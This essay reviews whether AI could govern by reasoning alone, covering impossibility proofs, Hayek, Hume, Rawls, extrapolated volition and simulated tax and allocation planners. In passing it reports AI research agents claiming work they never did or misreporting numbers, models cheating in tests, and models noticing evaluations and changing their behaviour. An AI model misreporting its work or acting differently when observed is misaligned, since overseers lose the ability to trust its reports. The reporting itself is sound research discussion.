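Some limits on reasoning will remain however much AI improves. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) proves that no AI system can be accurate, trusted and capable of human-level reasoning all at once. The paper gives these three terms special meanings, so its proof does not establish that machines should never govern.

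An *accurate* system never gives a wrong answer, though it may reply "don't know". Here, people *trust* a system if they assume it is accurate. A *human-level* system has some chance of solving each problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

In the simplest version of the proof, a system called A examines computer programs and reports whether they eventually stop. Someone writes a program, G, that begins by running A on G's own code. If A reports that G stops, G runs forever. If A reports anything else, G stops at once. Either definite answer would be wrong, so an accurate A has to report "don't know", and G then stops. Anyone who trusts A to be accurate can follow these steps and prove that G stops, but A can't report this without being wrong. Retraining A to recognise G doesn't help, because someone can write a new program that runs the retrained version in the same way.

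Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to other questions about what a program does, such as whether it ever enters a state defined in advance as harmful. They also prove a version for systems that give probabilities. If such a system always finishes and its probabilities are never off by more than 25 percentage points, then it always abstains on some program that provably stops at least 99% of the time.

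The theorem tells us little about governing. No real governor is accurate in this sense, and Nevada's contract allows for some mistakes. Failing to solve a single contrived puzzle also makes a system less than "human-level", even if it does everything else better than any official. People have a similar weakness. If someone asks Smith, "Will you answer no to this question?", he can't truthfully say yes or no, although everyone watching can see that he won't answer no. Panigrahy and Sharan don't argue that humans reason better overall, and they accept that an accurate, trusted system could solve a vast number of interesting problems.

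If a government used an AI system to approve other software, and some of that software consulted the same system, an accurate system would sometimes have to reply "don't know". Somebody else would then have to decide.

### Problems without an answer key

Most policy questions are unlike proofs because nobody can check the answer when it is given. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between how AI performs on tasks that are easy to verify and on open-ended ones. They cite results from a study that all three worked on, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The team gave an AI agent the research questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 worth of model use to answer each one. The researchers who wrote those two papers then graded the results.

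The agents did all the engineering without help, but the graders rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours. When AI reviewers criticised the work, the agents added caveats and continued. Both finished with more than half the model budget unspent. Two papers are a very small sample, the graders knew an AI had written them, and developers have since released stronger models.

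A larger test had a similar result. In *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026), nine AI agents each wrote 15 papers following up on work by scientists at American national laboratories. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions the scientists had listed for a good paper. Of these, 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they claimed work the agent had never done or gave numbers that didn't match its records. A minister who received a policy report with such faults might have no way of noticing them.

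The lack of an answer key explains only part of this. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human-designed one that the models hadn't seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain, even though the gain was easy to measure. Human experts also struggle without an answer key. Kirgis and colleagues cite two trials in which a leading AI conference sent the same papers to two committees, which disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

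These gaps may close, as many others have. A lasting argument against governing by reasoning alone would have to apply even to a perfect reasoner. The two candidates are that such a reasoner might lack facts it can't deduce and that it might lack an aim.

### Hayek on scattered knowledge

The economist Friedrich Hayek made the best-known argument about missing facts in "The Use of Knowledge in Society", his 1945 essay against central economic planning. He argued that nobody has all the information a planner would need, because it is spread among millions of people, who know which machine is idle, which supplier is always late, or which customer will accept a substitute. If a planner did have all of it, Hayek agreed, finding the best use of a country's resources would be a matter of logic.

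Hayek thought that prices let people use this knowledge without anyone collecting it. In his example, tin becomes scarce, perhaps because a source of supply has failed, so its price rises and the people who use it begin to economise. Hardly any of them need to know why it became scarce. Each of them knows what could replace tin in their own workshop, but a planner would have to ask them one by one.

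He later emphasised that some of this knowledge doesn't exist until people act. A town can ask its residents whether they would use a night bus, but many won't know until one is running and they are deciding whether to stay out late. The town can then learn from their choices what it couldn't have learned from their earlier answers.

Solving the market's equations by computer doesn't answer Hayek's objection, because somebody still has to find the numbers that go into them. The Polish economist Oskar Lange missed this in an early reply, published in 1967, which claimed that a computer could solve the equations in less than a second. A better reply today is that computers can also help gather the information. Phones, payments and sensors record much of what people do as they do it, and language models can interview millions of people in ordinary words and ask follow-up questions. A home-care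 system could find out that a neighbour brings an old man his dinner on Tuesdays, a detail that standard forms have no place for. Hayek thought that such knowledge couldn't reach a central authority as statistics, but people can convey a good deal of it in conversation.

Conversation works less well when people have a reason to misstate what they want or know. Suppose three households might share a £900 bus shelter. They have a reason to understate its value to them if each will pay in proportion to the value it reports, and to exaggerate if the council will pay. Better reasoning only partly solves this problem. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation, and either might value the item more, no procedure can guarantee every worthwhile trade without forcing someone to take part or using outside money.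 Their theorem applies to markets too, so it gives no general reason to prefer markets to planners.

Data collection can't supply knowledge that doesn't exist yet, such as who will use the night bus. The town has to run the bus to find out. A governor that does this and changes the timetable in response is no longer governing by reasoning alone. So the better a system answers Hayek's objection, the more it depends on feedback from the people it governs.

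Hayek's argument is strongest where people's circumstances differ and change quickly, as they do in trade. It is weaker for a pension formula, which needs only a few facts the state already holds. The argument also applies to human ministries, which have less information about the neighbour and his dinners than an AI system might gather by interviewing people at length.

### From facts to aims

Suppose a governor had every fact and worked out that a lower speed limit would save three lives a year and add 300,000 hours to drivers' journeys. It could not determine from those two numbers alone whether it should lower the limit.

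Weighing the lives saved against the time lost requires assumptions that aren't facts about traffic, and somebody has to accept or reject them. If each victim would have lived another 40 years, the lower limit saves about a million hours of life, far more than the 300,000 hours lost to slower driving. Comparing these totals assumes that an hour of slow driving is as bad as an hour of being dead, and that many small delays can add up to a death.

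David Hume observed in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that writers on morality moved from describing how things are to claiming how they ought to be, without explaining how the second followed from the first. On the usual reading, he meant that no conclusion about what to do follows from facts alone, so at least one premise has to contain an aim. A governor can derive smaller aims from larger ones, such as safer roads from fewer deaths, but it has to start with at least one aim it didn't derive.

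Philosophers have looked for cases where facts alone establish what someone ought to do. John Searle argued in 1964 that if Jones says "I promise to pay you five dollars", it follows that Jones ought to pay, because making a promise means taking on an obligation. A government has many facts of this kind. A system can work out from a statute and a claimant's age that the state owes her a pension. But it reaches a decision only if it accepts that it should do what the law requires. The law also leaves many questions open, including what next year's law should be.

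Another objection is that a good enough reasoner may be able to discover moral truths, much as Claude and Alpöge found a proof. Many philosophers believe that such truths exist, and Hume's argument doesn't refute them. But nobody could check the discovery. Mathematicians agreed on what the Riemann hypothesis was, and on what would count as a proof, long before anyone found one. If a system produced a supposed proof of how much a delay matters compared with a death, people who disagreed would reject one of its premises, and no proof checker could show that they were wrong.

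### Why reasonable people disagree

A governor could take its aims from the people it governs, but they disagree about what those aims should be. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls argued that people can disagree even when none of them is ignorant, selfish or bad at reasoning. Two thoughtful people can know the same facts about assisted dying and still disagree about whether the law should allow it. One might give more weight to a patient's control over her own death, and the other to the risk that frail people will feel pressure to die.

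Rawls called the sources of reasonable disagreement the burdens of judgment. The evidence is often complex, and people who agree on which considerations matter can still weigh them differently. Moral concepts are vague in hard cases. People's judgments also depend on the lives they have led, which differ a great deal in a modern society. He concluded that lasting disagreement is the normal result of people thinking freely.

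In *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others*, Takahashi (2026) argues that disagreement starts earlier, when people try to answer different questions. In a single public controversy, one person may see a safety risk, another a civil rights issue and a third an economic opportunity. Takahashi thinks this variety helps a society notice its mistakes, and wants AI to translate between points of view instead of choosing the right one. No experiments support this theory so far.

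Rawls didn't show what share of disagreements are reasonable. Some political disagreements are about facts, such as whether a rent cap reduces building, and better evidence could narrow them. A system that settled many such questions would do a lot of good, but nobody knows how many hard cases would remain.

### What people would want if they knew more

In his 2004 essay "Coherent Extrapolated Volition", Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, proposed a way to find agreement among people who disagree. He imagines Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Someone who wanted to help Fred would give him box B. Yudkowsky would have an AI system do something similar for all of humanity. It would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, and were more the people they wished to be, and act where those wishes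 agreed.

Doctors use a respectable everyday version of this idea when they ask an unconscious patient's family what she would have wanted. David Shalowitz and colleagues reviewed studies of such predictions in 2006 and found that relatives and other stand-ins were right 68% of the time. They were predicting the ordinary wishes of one person, usually someone they knew well. Yudkowsky's system would have to predict what billions of people would want if they knew more and thought faster than anyone does.

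There may also be no single answer to predict. Fred's case is easy because we know that he wants the diamond, and information changes only his choice of box. But information can also change what people want, and the order in which they get it may matter. Someone who spends a year in a monastery and then a year in business may end up with different values from someone who does them in reverse. The philosopher Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that a fully informed version of a person might be so changed that it is unclear why its wishes should have authority over the original. Whoever designs the procedure has to choose what people learn and in what order, and those choices can affect the result.

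Yudkowsky recognised that the improved wishes might conflict. He wanted the system to act only where they strongly agreed, and he thought it should be easier to block an action than to start one. This caution is sensible for a system with enormous power, but it doesn't work for an ordinary government. A finance ministry has to set some tax rate, and keeping last year's rate favours the people who liked it.

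Suppose the system reported that people would want compulsory military service if they knew more. They don't want it now, and they have no way to tell a correct extrapolation from a mistake or an excuse. Yudkowsky considered letting a human review the predicted outcome and veto it, which would at least catch obvious disasters. But the veto would also bring back human judgement where the system was supposed to improve on it. Even if the system correctly predicted that people would agree, they wouldn't actually have agreed, so the prediction wouldn't give it the right to rule.

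### Knowing people's values and weighing them

Language models have weakened a worry from the time when Yudkowsky wrote, that programmers would have to define everything people care about and would forget something. Today's models have learned from an enormous amount of human writing, so a model asked to plan a hospital's waiting lists will probably mention follow-up appointments even if nobody listed them. A government could describe its goal in a paragraph and let the model fill in what was left out, which should prevent many of the failures caused by incomplete objectives.

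A model can know what people want and still not act on it. In the British tests of cheating, models sometimes called their own behaviour wrong after they had cheated. But suppose developers solve that problem, and a model acts faithfully on perfect knowledge of everyone's values.

An AI system has to decide what a town of 1,000 people should do with a small public garden. It knows that 600 residents would rather have a car park and would each gain one unit of well-being from it, while 400 want to keep the garden and would each lose two. Majority rule would mean building the car park, but that would reduce total well-being, since the loss of 800 units outweighs the gain of 600. Some of the 400 value the garden because they pray there, and residents disagree about whether a religious reason should count for more or less than convenience. The decision will also affect people who move to the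 town in ten years, who have no opinion yet.

The model could survey residents on how to settle such conflicts, but they disagree about that too. Some believe in majority rule, and others think strong feelings should count for more. The model could look for a compromise that most residents would tolerate, and it might be very good at finding one. But choosing compromise over majority rule is itself a way of weighing people's values, and some residents would be worse off as a result.

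People often settle these questions without agreeing about them. A council votes, a court rules, or a minister sets a number, as the British Treasury did for the weight on poorer people's incomes. Once the weight is set, it is a fact that a machine can look up and apply more consistently than most officials would. But if no one has set it, a system that picks a weight is making the political decision itself, even if it knows exactly what everyone thinks.

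## Machine planners in simulated economies and communities

A government could have a machine test policies on simulated people first, to avoid making mistakes on real ones. For several years, researchers have used simulations to test planners, which are programs that set taxes or divide up work. These experiments come close to governing by reasoning alone, because the planner gets feedback only from simulated people.

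### The AI Economist

The best-known planner is the AI Economist, developed between 2020 and 2022 by a team led by researchers at the software company Salesforce. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020) describes a game in which four workers gather wood and stone, trade them, and build houses for coins. The least skilled worker earns about 11 coins for a house and the most skilled about 22. Each worker is a program that learns by trial and error to get more coins for less effort. Without being programmed to specialise, the less skilled workers learned to sell materials, and the most skilled learned to buy them and build houses.

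The planner learns at the same time. At the start of each of ten tax years, it sets a tax rate for each of seven income brackets, and the game shares the revenue equally among the workers. The planner can see what workers earn but not how skilled they are. When it changes the rates, the workers change how they work, and the planner then has to adapt.

Zheng and colleagues compared it with a standard formula that the economist Emmanuel Saez published in 2001, which gives the best tax rate at each level of income:

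$$\tau = \frac{1-G}{1-G+\alpha e}$$

Here *G* is how much society values an extra coin for people above that income, compared with an extra coin for the average person. The shape of the income distribution determines α. The elasticity, *e*, is how strongly people's earnings respond when they can keep more of each extra coin. The value judgement is in *G*: if a coin matters equally whoever gets it, *G* is 1 and the best tax rate is zero.

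The AI Economist scored 16% higher than Saez's tax formula on the measure it was trained to maximize. Compared with having no taxes, it raised equality by 47% and lowered total income by 11%.

In a second paper with the same main title, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) first tested the planner in a simple economy that fits Saez's assumptions. The planner set almost the same tax rates as Saez's formula, which is good evidence that the learning method works. In the full game, the planner outperformed the formula by 12% with four workers and 8.6% with ten.

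The formula did worse there because it assumes that one worker's response to a tax doesn't affect the others. In the game, a higher tax on the best builder's income led that worker to buy less wood and stone, so the poorest workers earned less too. A standard statistical estimate put the elasticity at 0.87, but Saez's formula worked best in the game with a value of about 3. If *G* is 0.2 and α is 2, the formula recommends a tax rate of 31% with an elasticity of 0.87 and 12% with an elasticity of about 3. The researchers used the elasticity that worked best for Saez's formula, so the comparison was fair.

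The workers also learned to avoid tax through a loophole created by the planner's own rates. In one version of the game, the planner set its highest rates on income between about 39 and 160 coins and lower rates on either side. A worker who earns 160 coins every year pays the high rates on 121 coins each time. A worker who alternates between 20 and 300 coins has the same average income but pays the high rates on 121 coins only every other year. The simulated workers learned to vary their incomes like this, but not under a simplified version of the American federal tax, whose rates rise steadily with income. The planner still got the best score.

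Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that they can't give an intuitive explanation of the tax rates the planner chose. A finance minister who adopted them could tell taxpayers only that the rates had scored well in a simulation.

### What the welfare formula rewards

The planner's main score is productivity, the sum of everyone's coins, multiplied by equality. Zheng and colleagues calculate equality by subtracting a rescaled Gini coefficient from 1. The Gini coefficient is a common measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one person has everything.

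This sounds like an even balance between two goals. But if we call the four workers' coins *x₁* to *x₄*, from poorest to richest, and multiply out the formula, we get:

$$\text{equality}\times\text{productivity} = 2x_1 + \tfrac{4}{3}x_2 + \tfrac{2}{3}x_3 + 0\,x_4$$

When the score is "equality times productivity", an extra coin for the poorest worker counts double, while an extra coin for the richest adds nothing to the score unless the planner taxes it and gives it to somebody else. Some people would accept that priority, but few would guess it from the score's name.

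The researchers also used a second social welfare function, which divides each worker's utility by the worker's income and adds the results. A worker's utility rises with coins and falls with effort. The 2021 paper calls this function "utilitarian", although the 2020 paper had used that name for counting everyone equally.

The choice of formula changed the ranking of the existing tax systems. Saez's rates always beat the American ones under the second formula, but the American rates often came out ahead under equality times productivity, especially with ten workers. A government using the simulation to choose between the two could therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on the formula. The AI Economist had the best average score under either formula, but only because the researchers retrained it for each one, and with ten workers it set different taxes for each.

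### Language models that set taxes

The simulated workers in the AI Economist have no information beyond their game. *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with language models, which can be given opinions. Each of its 100 workers is a copy of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, with an income level drawn from American census data and a written personality. One is a 32-year-old entrepreneur who feels that higher taxes punish success, and another is a teacher who thinks the wealthy should pay more. Each worker chooses how many hours to work per week, from 0 to 100.

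The planner is also a language model. It reads a summary of incomes and past scores, and each tax year it can raise or lower the rate in each of seven brackets by up to 20 points. Its score is the sum of the workers' utilities, each divided by the worker's income, as in the AI Economist's second formula. In the main version, workers also lose utility if they are dissatisfied with the taxes, so the score depends partly on a language model's estimate of what an entrepreneur or a teacher would resent.

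The planner's taxes scored 93% higher than current American rates. A version of Saez's taxes scored 114% higher than the American rates, although the researchers found it by starting from the planner's answer and adjusting it. According to the paper's abstract, the planner improves on Saez, but in the detailed results Saez's taxes scored higher in both economies tested. *TaxAgent* (2025) reports that another language-model planner did beat Saez's rates in its own simulation.

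The planner did better when tax years were longer. It reached 62% of the best possible score with tax years of 8 steps and 90% with tax years of 128 steps, because the longer years gave workers time to finish adjusting before the next change. At 128 steps per year, a run of 6,000 steps is about 47 tax years. No real government could experiment for that long, which is a good reason to simulate. But real people may take years to change careers or move house in response to a tax, while the simulated workers settle within a single tax year.

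Karten and colleagues also let the workers vote at the end of each year on whether to keep the planner or replace it with a challenger. In a society of three, two workers kept electing each other and left the third about 25% worse off. With 100 workers, the planner changed almost every year. Welfare jumped when the workers elected a good planner and drifted when they elected a bad one. The researchers think elections can sometimes lead to better taxes than a fixed formula.

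If the models predict people's reactions correctly, a government could use votes like these to foresee that a policy will be unpopular. But the votes aren't consent, and neither are the predicted wishes Yudkowsky describes.

### A benchmark for sharing out work

In both tax simulations, the planner had a numerical score to raise. In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) gave 20 language models vaguer instructions. They told each model that it was the mayor of a small town and had to assign tasks to 12 residents. The residents were smaller language models, and the tasks were mathematics problems and questions that required research. A resident earned a commission for each task, even if the answer was wrong, so more tasks meant more welfare. When an answer was wrong, the mayor could give the task to another resident.

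Each model went through 63 sequences of 50 tasks. The researchers grouped the tasks so that the same residents tended to do well throughout a sequence, which forced the mayor to choose between using the best workers and spreading the work around. The score was

$$(1-\text{Gini}) \times \text{return on investment}$$

The Gini coefficient measures how unequally the mayor shared out the tasks. Return on investment is the number of correct answers divided by their cost, which depends on how long the answers are and how fast the resident produces them. A small model that answers briefly can therefore have a higher return than a stronger one that writes at length.

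The researchers also scored some simple rules that involve no reasoning about fairness at all:

| Who assigns the tasks | Fairness (1 − Gini) | Return | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (best model) | 0.594 | 53.89 | 30.13 |
| Grok 4 | 0.619 | 34.93 | 22.20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.444 | 46.79 | 18.66 |
| GPT-5-High (lowest model) | 0.415 | 44.26 | 17.97 |
| Rule: whoever has had fewest tasks | 0.959 | 38.90 | 36.46 |
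| Rule: residents with the best returns | 0.250 | 122.19 | 31.24 |
| Rule: choose at random | 0.817 | 33.80 | 27.63 |
| Rule: one of the six best returns | 0.534 | 34.25 | 17.01 |

The scores differ a little from the product of the other two columns, probably because the researchers averaged over the sequences after multiplying.

Fifteen of the 20 models scored below random choice. Every model scored below both the rule that gives each task to whoever has had the fewest and the rule that pursues returns and ignores fairness. Skill in conversation didn't help much. GPT-5-High, which tied for second place on a popular ranking of chatbots, came last.

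### What a low score means

Shi and colleagues conclude that most of the models have a utilitarian preference for efficiency over equality. Their instructions make this hard to establish. They told the models to allocate work "fairly and efficiently" and showed them the return and the Gini coefficient after each assignment, but never the formula that combined the two. A model that gave returns somewhat more weight than the formula did would lose points while still following its instructions.

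The ranking also depends on the formula. If we gave fairness less weight by using its square root, most of the models would beat random choice on the published averages, and DeepSeek-V3 would beat the rule favouring whoever had received least. The benchmark can't show that this weighting would be wrong.

Some of the results don't depend on this choice. DeepSeek-V3 was both fairer and more efficient than GPT-5-High, so any formula that rewards both qualities would rank it higher. Even judged on returns alone, GPT-5-High did badly, because the rule that ignored fairness earned nearly three times as much.

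A likely reason is that GPT-5-High relied too heavily on the residents' results on general ability tests, which the researchers gave each mayor at the start. Its assignments followed these results more closely than DeepSeek-V3's did, with correlations of 0.80 and 0.56. Human employers make the same mistake when they keep preferring an impressive CV to a good record in the job. Better reasoning could fix this failure to learn from evidence without anyone having to settle what fairness requires.

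The models all date from 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to how current models would perform. The doubts about the formula would apply to newer models too.

### Shorter answers, threats and temptations

The researchers then changed the instructions to see how stable the models' choices were. When they asked for only one short sentence of reasoning, eight of the nine models shared out the work less equally. DeepSeek-V3's Gini coefficient rose from 0.41 to 0.58. Shi and colleagues describe the change as a shift towards efficiency, but returns rose for only five of the models and fell for the other four. The instruction did not shorten the answers of OpenAI's o3.

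In another test, the mayor received either a threat of dismissal for being unfair or an offer of a stronger hold on office for being fair. Across ten models, each message raised fairness by an average of 0.08. The threat lowered the return by about 6 points, and the offer lowered it by about 7. Gentler appeals to justice and shared values had less than half as much effect on the overall score.

The researchers infer that models respond more to consequences than to principles. But the threat and the temptation both began by telling the mayor that it "must be fair", while the gentler appeals didn't, so the models may simply have obeyed that order. Checking this would require testing the order without the threat.

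A sentence of text was enough to change how a model shared out work, whichever part of the message mattered. A government could use such messages to correct a planner, but a person who gained access to the planner's instructions could use them to favour their friends. Even with these messages, no model scored as well as the rule that picks whoever has had the fewest tasks.

### An organisation that succeeds while trust falls

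Planners are usually scored as if people will accept whatever they decide. *Do You Trust the Process?* (Balepur, Pei and Sundaram, 2025) simulates a community where people might refuse. An aid organisation distributes something useful, such as solar panels or cooking stoves, to 15 households over 25 rounds. Each household accepts what it is offered with a probability equal to its trust in the organisation. After each round, half of a household's new trust comes from its old trust, and the other half depends on how much it has received and how equally its neighbours have been treated.

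The organisation learns by trial and error to maximise its own score, which combines the good it does with the money it saves. The researchers varied the weight on saving money, and when it was high, the organisation learned to give almost nothing to anyone. Its score was very good, but trust fell. The result still counted as "somewhat fair" on the fairness measure, because households that all receive almost nothing are nearly equal.

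When the researchers gave saving and helping equal weight, the organisation often served only one or two households, and fairness fell sharply. Information about how much each household trusted the organisation didn't reliably help. Where trust was low, the organisation scored better with this information, but the community was no better off. The researchers suspect that the organisation used it to skip households that were likely to refuse.

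A version that had to estimate trust from who accepted and who refused treated the community more fairly in most cases, but scored worse by its own measure. Penalising the organisation for serving fewer than half of the households improved fairness and trust in some cases, but again lowered the organisation's score.

These results show how an objective can reward neglect, but they can't be used to predict how much trust a real agency would lose. The researchers chose the equation for trust, and their settings make the budget tiny. On a scale from 0 to 1, trust would settle at about 0.20 if everyone received the same negligible amount, and at only about 0.25 if the organisation divided its entire budget equally. In both cases, a community that began with trust of 0.8 would lose most of it.

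In the model, isolated households are also more trusting because they have no neighbours whose treatment they can compare with their own. An organisation in this simulation could therefore keep more trust by preventing people from comparing how it treats them.

### Whether simulated people behave like people

The workers in the AI Economist pursue coins and leisure. Real people also care about their colleagues, misunderstand tax forms and stay in jobs out of habit. The game also has no schools, illness or old age. *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), a follow-up by the same developers, presents its work as a proof of concept and doesn't endorse its policies for real use.

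The problem extends well beyond taxes. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) concludes that the method's successes depend on accurate simulators, and warns that its algorithms can settle on a poor policy without any sign that something is wrong. A planner that exploits an error in its simulator would look as if it had found a clever policy.

Language models might make more realistic simulated citizens, since they have learned from what people write. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, compared 12 of them with people in published experiments. In one experiment, four players each receive 20 points a round and decide how many to put into a shared pot. Every point in the pot gives each player 0.4 points, so a contribution raises the group's total but leaves the contributor with less. People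 typically contribute about half their points at first and less as the game goes on.

Eight of the 11 models with usable results gave about as much as people do in the first round, but none matched how much people give by the end. The later mismatch is a serious weakness in a simulation of tax policy, because a planner needs to know what people will do after they have adjusted to a change.

Trivial details also affected the models. In another game, listing the two actions in the opposite order lowered one model's cooperation rate by 58 percentage points. Some models seemed to be repeating the results of famous experiments instead of responding to the situation. In the usual version of a bargaining game, one player offers a share of 100 points, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. Bin Tareaf changed the rules so that a player who refused got 40 points, which made it sensible to refuse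 any offer below 40. Only one of the 12 models used 40 as its cutoff. He concludes that such simulated societies can support "exploratory claims and no more".

All 12 models were small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, and larger ones might do better. But a newer and more capable model isn't necessarily more like a person. In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked language models the same questions about dividing pirate treasure that 150 people had answered. In one question, four pirates share treasure that a participant values at $236. The participant's own share is worth $73, which is more than a quarter of the total, but another pirate might still have got a larger share.

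OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra gave the same answer as the matching person 61% of the time, compared with 67% for Phi-4, a much older and smaller model. People disagree with one another about these questions, so no model could have matched everyone. The models were more likely than people to call a division fair when no pirate would prefer another's share. They almost never accepted a swap that helped someone else but left them worse off, though some people did. If simulated taxpayers are more selfish than real ones, a planner could overestimate how strongly people would resist paying for one another.

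Giving simulated people written personas may not make them behave like real people. *LLM-based Human Simulations Have Not Yet Been Reliable* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that personas explained less than 10% of the variation in people's judgements. A model told that it is a 45-year-old teacher may give a plausible speech about taxes but still not make the decisions about work that a teacher would.

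### Models that notice they are being tested

A language model can infer that its economy may be a simulation, which a planner such as the AI Economist can't do because it has no information about anything outside that economy. Wang and colleagues cite research in which models recognised a test, worked out its purpose and changed their behaviour. Psychologists have a similar problem with human volunteers, and often deal with it by hiding the purpose of an experiment.

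The benchmark with the mayor is easy to identify as a test, because it describes the town's residents by their scores on MMLU and other well-known tests of AI systems and gives them names like AAA and KKK. A model that identified it as a test might share out the work more fairly than it would in a real town, which would inflate its score. It might instead take less care because nobody's livelihood was at stake, and so score too low. Researchers could check for either effect by giving a model real and simulated cases with the same facts and comparing its decisions.

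## What people accept in voting experiments and surveys

Some researchers have let planners set the rules for people playing games for money, because simulations can't test whether real people would tolerate a planner. Other researchers have asked people whether they would want an AI system to make government decisions.

### A planner trained to win votes

Most planners maximise a formula that their designers chose. To avoid choosing one themselves, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind trained a program to share out money in whatever way would win the most votes from the people receiving it (*Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, 2022).

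Four people play an investment game for ten rounds. Each round, one player receives 10 coins, and the other three each receive the same amount, which is 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 coins depending on the game. Players privately decide how many coins to put into a shared fund and keep the rest. The fund grows by 60%, and a scheme then divides it among them.

The researchers compared their planner with three schemes from political philosophy. If the richer player puts in 5 of her 10 coins and three poorer players each put in their 2 coins, the fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6.

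| Scheme | How it divides the fund | Richer player gets | Each poorer player gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Libertarian | 1.6 coins for every coin put in | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| Liberal egalitarian | By the fraction of their own coins that players put in | 2.5 | 5.0 |

Each scheme has a weakness. Equal shares tempt people to free-ride, as in the shared-pot game that Bin Tareaf gave to language models, and free-riding shrinks the fund. The libertarian scheme removes that temptation but preserves the initial inequality. Under the liberal egalitarian scheme, the richer player in the example puts in 5 coins and gets half of them back. Real players in her position contributed less when the others were poorer, which left less for everyone.

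Training on live players would have been too slow and expensive, so the researchers used about 4,000 records from pilot games to train neural networks that imitate how people play. In the pilot games, the best predictor of a person's vote was their payout divided by the number of coins they started with. Each simulated player therefore tended to vote for the scheme that gave it the higher ratio, and the planner learned by trial and error to win these votes. The researchers then tested the planner on real people, used the new data to improve the simulated players, and repeated the process.

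The planner was therefore maximising predicted votes. An extra coin raises the ratio five times as much for a player who starts with 2 coins as for one who starts with 10, which probably explains part of why the planner favoured poorer players.

In the final test, new groups of four played ten rounds under the planner's scheme and ten under a rival scheme, in varying order. They then voted on which scheme to use in a paid bonus game. Each scheme's chance of being chosen equalled its share of the four votes, so nobody could gain by voting tactically.

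| Rival to the planner's scheme | Votes for the planner's scheme |
|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 513 of 776 (66%) |
| Libertarian | 450 of 740 (61%) |
| Liberal egalitarian | 951 of 1,744 (55%) |
| Planner trained on self-interested players | 421 of 736 (57%) |
| Trained human referees | 62% of 244 players |

The paper reports 2,508 participants in the first three comparisons, although the votes add up to 3,260. The planner's narrowest win was over the liberal egalitarian scheme, but when the poorer players had only 2 coins each, it got 47% of the votes, which was not reliably different from a tie.

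The winning scheme resembles the liberal egalitarian one, with a penalty added. It pays people according to the fraction of their coins they contribute, but returns almost nothing to anyone who contributes less than about half. Koster and colleagues gave the planner no memory, partly to make its scheme this easy to describe.

The last two comparisons are the most relevant to governing by reasoning alone. One rival planner had learned from simulated players who pursued their own earnings, instead of from imitations of real people. It paid most of the fund to the three poorer players, who held three of the four votes. When real people played, the richer players soon stopped contributing, and everybody ended up with less. When all four players started with 10 coins, the two planners did equally well. So in this game, data about real behaviour improved on the assumption of rational self-interest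 only when players started with unequal amounts.

The human referees were 61 former players who had trained for about an hour and earned £2 for each vote they won. They were less willing than the planner to give the richer player a low payout, and they rewarded poorer players too little for contributing most of what they had. This comparison used only one distribution of coins, and an hour of training doesn't give someone a policymaker's expertise, but the referees are still a fair human baseline for this game.

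*Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version in which the planner began with a random scheme and improved it using people's votes, so the researchers didn't have to supply any rival schemes. After about seven cycles, the planner's scheme was more popular than strong ones that people had designed.

### When the better planner is less popular

Another DeepMind experiment used welfare as the objective instead of votes. In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour in a common-pool resource* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025), four players depend on a pool that starts with 200 units. Each round, a planner offers each of them some units, and they choose how much to keep and how much to give back. Whatever they give back grows by 40%, but the pool cannot exceed 200 units, and the game ends if it runs out. If everyone keeps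 29% of what they receive, the pool lasts indefinitely, but each player would earn more in the short run by keeping everything.

The planner maximised the total that the four players kept over 40 rounds. The first test involved 640 people in 160 groups. Forty groups played under the planner, and the rest played under one of three simple rules. The first rule made equal offers to all players. People kept too much, the pool usually collapsed, and only 5% of games finished with all four players still taking part. The second rule made offers in proportion to what each player had last given back, so anyone who gave back nothing received nothing and could never give anything back again. Under this rule, 60% of games lasted to the end, but none with all four players. The third rule, a half-and-half mixture of the other two, kept all four players in until the end in 30% of games.

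The planner was less forgiving than the equal rule and more forgiving than the proportional rule. When players gave nothing back, it usually cut them off for one to five rounds, then made them a generous offer to bring them back in. It was stricter when the pool was low and shared more equally when the pool was full. Its players together kept about 150% more than players under the proportional rule, the best of the three rules, and their shares were more equal. The pool survived in 65% of the planner's games, and in most of those all four players were still taking part.

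The researchers then wrote a rule of their own that imitates the planner. It mixes equal and proportional offers, and the weight on equality depends on the size of the pool, *R*:

$$w = \left(\frac{R}{200}\right)^{22}$$

When the pool is full, everyone gets the same amount. The weight on equality is only 32% when the pool holds 190 units, and 10% at 180. The rule therefore lets the pool recover before helping people who have dropped out, because an earlier offer would be too small for them to do much with.

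In a final comparison with 80 groups for each, players earned more in total under an improved version of the planner than under this rule, though the planner divided the money less equally. Players' approval was not the planner's objective, and they clearly preferred the rule. They rated it fairer and easier to understand, and were more willing to play under it again.

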